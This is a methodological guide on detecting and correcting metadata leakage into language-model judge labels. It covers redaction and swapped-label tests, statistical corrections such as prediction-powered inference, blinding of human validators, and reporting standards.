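Each judge needs to be tested separately, because the same information can shift different judges' ratings in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate answers with and without the opinions of six invented peers. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B rated the same answer higher when all the peers were correct and lower when they were all wrong. Four other judges did the opposite. Averaging the judges' ratings would have cancelled out much of the shift, but a later study that used only one of these judges would have had that judge's full shift in its results.

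### Allowing for disagreement between repeated runs

Judges sometimes change a label when they get exactly the same prompt again, so the flag may not have caused all 93 changes in the example. Running the prompt without the flag a second time shows how many changes to expect anyway. If the label appears in 3% of traces and disappears in another 3%, in both groups, that makes 36 changes, so the flag accounts for roughly the other 57.

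D itself needs no such correction. Two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable, so chance changes in the two directions cancel out on average, and the standard error already includes the noise they add. Calculating D for the two identical runs is still a useful check. It should be close to zero, here with a standard error of 2 points. If it isn't, something else changed between the runs, perhaps the model behind the provider's interface. Sending the prompts for all conditions in one random order guards against this.

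To test whether models rely on dates when judging if a text is by a human or an AI, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. For three frontier models, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed on either of two questions, no more than when they reran the original prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 verdicts about who had the ideas, 29 of them towards "AI", which is too lopsided to look like noise.

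With a noisy judge, the researcher can run each prompt several times and average the labels for each trace. The change is then a fraction instead of −1, 0 or +1, and the formula becomes

√(s_R²/300 + s_W²/300)

where s_R and s_W are the standard deviations of the changes in the right and wrong traces. More repeats help only up to a point, because they don't make the sample of traces any larger.

Conclusions about a single trace require repeated calls. In Popov's first experiment, 95% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores for one text under one file name fell between 0.52 points below and 0.72 points above their average. One call under each of two file names would therefore not be enough to detect a half-point shift caused by the name.

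The test should also use the same software as the real annotation, because a judge that passes in a test script may not pass inside another tool. When Popov pasted one text into the prompt through an API, a file name crediting Claude raised Sonnet's score by 0.69. Pasting the text through a different interface reduced the effect to 0.01, and when the text was uploaded as a file, the file name lowered the score by 0.28. This is only an illustration, since it involved one judge and one text.

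### Swapped-label test

A redaction check shows that a field changes the labels, but not whether it makes them worse. Extra information can help a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges had F1 scores between 0.19 and 0.22 without the source material and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. F1 combines the share of a judge's detections that are real with the share of real cases it detects. Guerra and colleagues' judges rated known-correct answers 1.59 points above known-wrong ones when they had no reference answer, and 3.30 points above when they had one. So when showing the judge the flag removes 30 labels from wrong traces, some of those labels may have been mistakes.

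The swapped-label test separates the two effects. The judge labels every trace once with the flag "correct" and once with "incorrect", whatever the truth. Continuing the example with invented numbers:

| | Told "correct" | Told "incorrect" | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right traces | 48% | 33% | 15 points |
| Wrong traces | 44% | 31% | 13 points |

Each row compares the same traces under different claims, so only the claim can explain the difference, which averages 14 points. With true flags alone, the gap is 17 points (48% versus 31%), and the claim accounts for 14 of them. The other 3 are the average gap between right and wrong traces under the same claim, which is well within chance for groups of this size.

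The 14-point average largely excludes any gain in accuracy the judge might get from a true flag. The true flag is "correct" in the first row and "incorrect" in the second, so the gain enters the two rows with opposite signs. If it is equally large in both, it cancels in the average.

The label has to be one that shouldn't depend on the claim. The score used in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) doesn't meet this condition. Judges saw two database entries and a system's decision on whether both refer to the same thing, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified the decision. Reversing the decision moved the score by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs, even with an eight-step prompt that told the judge to rely on the evidence. A good judge should lower its score when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one, so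 these shifts don't by themselves show a fault.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal therefore also counted how often the score moved towards the new decision. A judge that follows the evidence should move its score that way in at most about half of the pairs, and under that prompt the judges stayed at or below half in 12 of 15 conditions. Ravideshik and Kejriwal conclude that the displayed decision strongly affects the score, but not that the effect is always a bias. The result for self-correction is much easier to interpret, because the definition of self-correction doesn't mention the final answer, so the score shouldn't change at all.

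False claims also have to be believable. Any current model can check that the train arrives at 16:15, and a judge that notices a false flag may start to ignore flags, so the test would understate the effect of true ones. Problems that the judge can't solve are safer.

Other fields need different swaps. A tester can swap names between models and shuffle difficulty ratings across traces. A false reference answer should be a plausible mistake, such as another model's wrong answer. Chae and colleagues used the same crossed design for authorship. Labels from false claims should stay in a separate file so that nobody later analyses them as data.

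### Why agreement, explanations and instructions are weak evidence

Showing every judge the same flag can raise their agreement, which researchers often cite as evidence that the labels are sound. Suppose two judges agree on 95% of clear traces, and a fifth of all traces are borderline. Without the flag, they agree on half of the borderline traces, so they agree on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% overall. If both follow the flag on every borderline trace, their overall agreement rises to 96%, even though the labels have become more biased.

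Using judges from different companies doesn't solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the judges' errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. A judge's agreement with itself isn't better evidence either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges that had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but were severely biased by the order in which they saw two answers.

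Agreement with people has the same weakness if the people see what the judge saw. In *RITE* (2026), which tests how shopping agents cope with faulty tools, participants first labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's labels. They then saw the judge's labels and reasons, but couldn't change their first answers. The majority's first label matched the judge's on 76 runs, and in 22 of the other 24 the majority thought the agent had solved the task and the judge didn't. After seeing the judge's labels and reasons, participants accepted 84% of the labels. The two percentages are calculated slightly differently, but *RITE* rightly treats the first as the main result.

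A judge's explanation can omit information that changed its verdict or cite information that barely affected it. In Marioriyad and colleagues' study, the judges hardly ever mentioned the labels that had changed their verdicts. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence in 9.5% of its explanations of human-written texts, although changing the dates had almost no effect on its verdicts.

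Telling a judge to ignore the metadata doesn't ensure that it will. In Jhang's hindsight experiments, models told to set aside a known outcome overcorrected. Asking for more careful reasoning can also backfire. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges two summaries by the same model, labelled as if different kinds of system had written them. The labels alone moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' verdicts towards the favoured side, and a structured-reasoning prompt increased the shift for every judge. A researcher who wants to rely on an instruction should test it as a separate condition in the redaction check, where D has to fall to about zero.

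In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), one of the two human annotators worked from a form that left out the name of the experimental condition, which made the blinding "a property of the file and not of an instruction". It makes sense to blind a judge model in the same way, by leaving the information out of its input.

### When a test fails

Researchers should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results, because a disappointing number is easy to explain away afterwards. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), a study of removing personal details from text, is a good example. It named GPT-4.1 as its main judge in advance and required that judge to find at least 70% of the known facts in unedited passages. GPT-4.1 found 66.5%, so the study drew no conclusion from any of its judges, even though another judge passed and gave favourable results.

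The limit for D should depend on the effect under study. If a difference of 6 points would be interesting, a leak of 3 is too much. A judge should pass only if the whole interval lies inside the limit. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because a small test nearly always produces one. With 30 traces in each group instead of 300, the percentages in the example would give an interval of about −2 to 36 points. Showing that a leak is smaller than 3 points takes around 1,300 right and 1,300 wrong traces if 15% of the labels change.

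If a judge fails the test, the researcher should first remove one field at a time to find the one responsible. If the definition of the behaviour doesn't need that field, the researcher should withhold it, label all the traces again and repeat the test on a fresh sample. If the definition does need it, the researcher should collect that label in a separate pass. The researcher shouldn't keep trying different judges until one passes, because with enough attempts one will pass by luck.

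When it's unclear whether the correctness flag helped the judge, people can settle it by reading the traces whose labels changed. The example has 93 of these, which would take perhaps two days. The readers shouldn't know which answers were correct or which prompt produced each label. If they prefer the labels made with the flag clearly more than half the time, and about as often for correct traces as for incorrect ones, the flag mostly helped, and the judge without it needs a better definition or a stronger model. If they agree with most of the labels added to correct traces but think most of those removed from incorrect traces should have stayed, the judge was using the flag to find behaviours in correct traces and overlook them in incorrect ones.

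## Correcting exposed labels and reporting what the judge saw

Researchers often discover a leak after the labelling is finished, when the labels may already be in a paper or a public dataset. The best remedy is to run the judge on every trace again without the metadata. The next best is to do this for a random subset and estimate how far the metadata shifted the labels. The last option is to correct the labels using error rates measured against human labels, which takes hundreds of human labels and usually leaves a wide margin of error. But the judge still makes mistakes without the metadata, and only human labels can correct those, so a study that has the resources for both relabelling and human correction should do both.

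### Relabelling without the metadata

A full rerun costs about as much as the first run. If the provider has withdrawn the original judge, a newer one can replace it, as long as it labels every trace. Mixing old and new labels would introduce differences that come from the judges rather than the traces.

Relabelling a subset makes sense when the traces are long or the judge is expensive. In the redaction check described earlier, the correctness flag widened the gap between right and wrong traces by 17 points. Suppose the full dataset has 6,000 right and 4,000 wrong traces, with a 17-point gap in the exposed labels. Subtracting the flag's effect leaves a gap of zero, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. The standard error from the 600 blind labels alone would be 4.0 points, so the exposed labels add a little information. Relabelling all 10,000 traces would reduce the standard error to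 1.0 point.

The estimated shift applies only to the comparison it was measured for. A researcher who also wants to correlate the labels with trace length has to estimate the shift in that correlation separately, but can reuse the same 600 traces.

### Correcting with error rates

If people label a random sample of traces, the researcher can estimate the judge's hit rate s and false-alarm rate f and work back from the labelled share q to the true share p:

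p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

In the earlier self-correction example, the exposed judge labelled 48% of correct traces and 31% of incorrect ones as self-correcting, although the true share was 40% in both groups. The correction works if it uses separate error rates for each group.

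| | Right traces | Wrong traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled share | 48% | 31% | 17 points |
| Corrected with separate rates | (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40% | (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 40% | 0 points |
| Corrected with pooled rates | (0.48 − 0.14) / (0.82 − 0.14) = 50% | (0.31 − 0.14) / (0.82 − 0.14) = 25% | 25 points |

The judge found 328 of the 400 real cases (0.82) and raised 84 false alarms in the other 600 traces (0.14). These pooled rates are accurate for the dataset as a whole, but using them to correct the labels assumes that the gap came from the traces. Dividing by 0.68, the difference between the two rates, then enlarges the gap. A researcher who corrected the labels this way would report a larger false effect than one who left them alone, and would probably trust it more.

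Researchers therefore have to split the validation sample by the variable that leaked to the judge. If the judge saw five difficulty levels, each level needs its own error rates. If it saw both difficulty and correctness, each combination needs its own, which soon requires more human labels than most studies can collect.

Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, which is not true of an exposed judge. They suggest extending it by estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. Right and wrong traces can be used as groups in the same way.

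Fiedler found the same failure in real data. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But in the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the verdicts on both models with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

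Using one shared set of error rates remains common because it requires fewer labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made similar points. Its verdicts on 65,704 pairs were then corrected using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. This assumes that the rates are constant across the full set, as acknowledged in the paper.

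The correction also fails when the judge almost never gives a label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. With q at zero, the formula can't return a positive share. The confidence-calibration label in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* could have a similar problem, since the judge gave it to only 0.6% of wrong traces. If the judge's hit rate for this label is also close to zero, s − f is tiny, and a small mistake in either rate could move the corrected share by tens of percentage points.

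### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without estimating hit rates and false-alarm rates. For the share of traces with a behaviour, it has four steps:

1. The judge labels every trace.
2. People label a random sample of the same traces.
3. The researcher subtracts the human share from the judge's share within that sample, which gives the judge's average error.
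4. The researcher subtracts this error from the judge's share in the remaining traces.

In the example, the judge's self-correction rate is 8 points too high for right traces and 9 points too low for wrong ones. Subtracting each group's own error gives 48 − 8 = 40% and 31 + 9 = 40%. The average error across all traces is only about 1 point, and subtracting it from both groups would leave the 17-point gap in place. That would do less harm than the pooled error-rate correction but would be no more useful. For a regression, the method corrects the coefficient itself, using the change in the estimate when human labels replace the judge's.

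*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, if the human-labelled traces are a random sample. The paper also proves that the estimate is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. If the judge is useless, it uses only the human labels.

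To see the difference in precision in the example, suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong traces, and the judge has labelled enough traces that chance error in its own shares is negligible. The 95% margins around the estimated gap are then as follows.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±13.6 points |
| Separate error rates | ±14.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±10.7 points |
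| PPI++ | ±9.9 points |

With this judge, the error-rate correction works slightly worse than discarding the judge's labels. PPI++ almost doubles the effective number of human labels, but a margin of 5 points would still require about 780 human labels.

Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction can use rates measured on a dataset where the behaviour is more or less common, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates in both datasets. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage because it needs human labels from the dataset under study.

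Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, argues that researchers should correct judge labels however well the judge agrees with people. In one simulation with a strongly biased judge, about 37% of tests gave false positives despite a κ of 0.81, compared with an accepted rate of 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and refuses to calculate corrected statistics with fewer than 15. The margins above suggest that 30 labels are enough for the method to work but far too few to detect a small leak.

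Replacing the judge's label wherever a human label exists corrects only those traces. If people relabel a random fifth of the traces in the example, a false gap of about 14 points remains. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) also warns that the machine labels left in such a mixture can bias the result.

### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning suits studies with several explanatory variables, or with a human sample that deliberately includes more of some traces than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for regressions in which the label is the outcome, such as a regression of self-correction on correctness, difficulty and length. The steps are:

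1. Give every trace a known, non-zero probability π of receiving a human label, and draw the sample accordingly.
2. Divide the traces into groups, such as five. For each group, train a model on the human-labelled traces in the other groups to predict the human label from the judge's label and the explanatory variables. Call its prediction g.
3. Calculate a corrected label for every trace. It is g if nobody labelled the trace, and g + (y − g)/π if a person gave it the label y.
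4. Run the planned regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose π is 0.1 and g is 0.6. The corrected label is 0.6 for an unlabelled trace, 4.6 if a person found the behaviour and −5.4 if a person didn't. These values make no sense for single traces, but their average is correct. If the behaviour really occurs in 40% of such traces, the average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.4 × 4.6 − 0.6 × 5.4) = 0.4, even though the model predicted 0.6.

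The coefficients therefore approach their true values as the sample grows, and the confidence intervals are valid in large samples even if the judge's errors depend on correctness. This guarantee requires that π is known, that the human labels are accurate, and that all the traces are available when the researcher draws the sample.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of about 500 texts each, with 100 human labels per dataset. Its 95% intervals contained the true share of a category 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 0% to 67% for intervals based on the raw machine labels.

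Other work suggests that 100 labels is close to the minimum. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, using at least 200 expert labels because results became unstable with fewer. Design-based supervised learning had the smaller error on average, but on one dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice for a researcher who wants the more predictable method.

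The leaked variable is easy to account for when sampling traces for human labeling. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) traces how speeches changed over time, so it drew its human-labeled sample separately from each decade, with a different π for each. For a judge that saw whether the traces were correct, the equivalent is to sample correct and incorrect traces separately and include correctness among the variables that predict the human label.

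Behavioral Lift uses the behaviour label to predict accuracy, which the original method didn't cover. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists two R packages, dsl and pspa, that handle labels as either predictors or outcomes. A simple Lift can be calculated from just the corrected shares and the overall accuracy.

### Blinding the people who check the judge

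These corrections all assume the human labels are correct. If the human labelers also see whether each answer was right and react as the judge did, they will find self-correction in about 48% of traces with right answers and 31% of those with wrong answers. The judge's measured error will then be close to zero in both groups, so the correction won't remove the false gap.

Chew and Williams (2026) note in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that even a majority vote passes on the bias of its voters. They have an expert label a random part of the human sample, then use those labels to correct the rest. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The expert has to be blind as well, or the correction will move the labels towards the expert's bias.

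Showing people the judge's label causes a similar problem. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a model's suggestions moved their own labels towards them. The model's F1 against these labels rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. If people in the self-correction example accepted the judge's label on every borderline trace, the judge's hit rate would look close to 1 and its false-alarm rate close to 0, so there would seem to be almost nothing to correct.

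This makes some published validation figures hard to compare. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators read the judge's scores and reasons and marked 97.5% of them as reasonable. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people marked 450 answers as right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts or reasons, and agreed with the judge on 419 (93%). The second figure is lower but is much better evidence. In 22 of the 31 disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that people rejected.

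Those annotators saw the reference answer because they needed it to mark answers. People who label behaviours should use a form that omits correctness, the reference answer, difficulty, the model's name and the judge's label. If a behaviour's definition refers to correctness, they will need to see that field, and no human sample can then separate its proper use from the bias it introduces. The remaining option is to split the definition, as described earlier.

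### Comparisons within one question or one model

Comparing traces within a group removes the effect of a leaked field only if the field has the same value throughout the group.

| What the judge saw | Comparing traces of one question | Comparing traces by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Removes the leak | Leaves it |
| Model identity | Leaves it if several models answered | Removes it |
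| Correctness | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Reference answer | Leaves it, because the judge can work out which traces are right | Leaves it |
| Experimental condition | Leaves it | Leaves it |

An entry of "removes" in the table holds only if the judge reacts to the field in the same way throughout the group. Even then, a leaked model name can distort later comparisons with other models.

Comparing right and wrong traces within each question also discards every question that the models always get right or always get wrong. The result then applies mainly to problems of medium difficulty.

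Arawjo recommends comparisons on the same items because they cancel shared noise, which narrows the confidence interval. These comparisons don't cancel a judge's errors when the errors differ between models. In Fiedler's biology test, both models answered the same questions, but the judge still made different errors on each model.

### What to report

Reporting standards for judge models are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request from the US standards agency NIST for comments by March 2026 on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for the judge's model, prompt and configuration, and for independent checks of its reliability or bias. Arawjo's checklist adds how the researchers sampled items for human labelling and whether they kept those items separate from those used to tune the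 judge. Fiedler's checklist asks for the judge's error rates, with intervals, and for how much those rates differ between models. Neither checklist has a separate item for what the human raters could see. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) comes closer to addressing leakage. It advises researchers to blind the judge to the experimental condition and validate it on a stratified human sample.

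Researchers should publish the judge's complete prompt, including any examples, and list the fields they had but withheld, since the prompt shows only what the judge received. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples with mostly positive verdicts raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, while an equal skew towards negative verdicts had no comparable effect. The other questions in the prompt can also affect the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that scoring each criterion separately instead of all together changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models.

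| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Fields shown | Every field in the finished prompt, and the definition that needs it |
| Fields withheld | Every field that the researchers had but left out |
| Clues left in the trace | Answers, model names or signs of length that remain, and how well the judge could guess the withheld fields from them |
| Prompts | The full text with examples, all questions in their order, the reply format, and the judge's version, settings and dates |
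| Leakage tests | The sample size, the shift with its interval, the disagreement between identical runs, and the limit set in advance |
| Human validators | How the researchers drew the sample, what the people could see, and the judge's error rates for each group in the analysis |
| Correction | The method, with results before and after |

A few sentences can cover most of this. *SGHA* (2026), which compares methods for finding research problems, states that its judges didn't see which method had produced each candidate, and that the researchers used the key only after scoring. A fuller statement for a study of reasoning traces, with invented results, might read:

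> The judge (model, version, dates) received the behaviour definitions and the trace. We withheld the question, the reference answer, correctness, difficulty, the model's name and the token count. We replaced the final answer with a placeholder, but the judge could still partly guess correctness from the intermediate results (index 0.29). In a test on 600 traces, adding a correctness flag widened the gap in self-correction between right and wrong traces by 17 points (95% interval 11 to 23), so we analysed only the blind labels. Two people labelled a random sample of 100 right and 100 wrong traces without seeing the withheld fields or the judge's labels. The judge's hit rate was 0.80 and its false-alarm rate 0.10 in both groups. The supplement contains the full prompts and all the labels.
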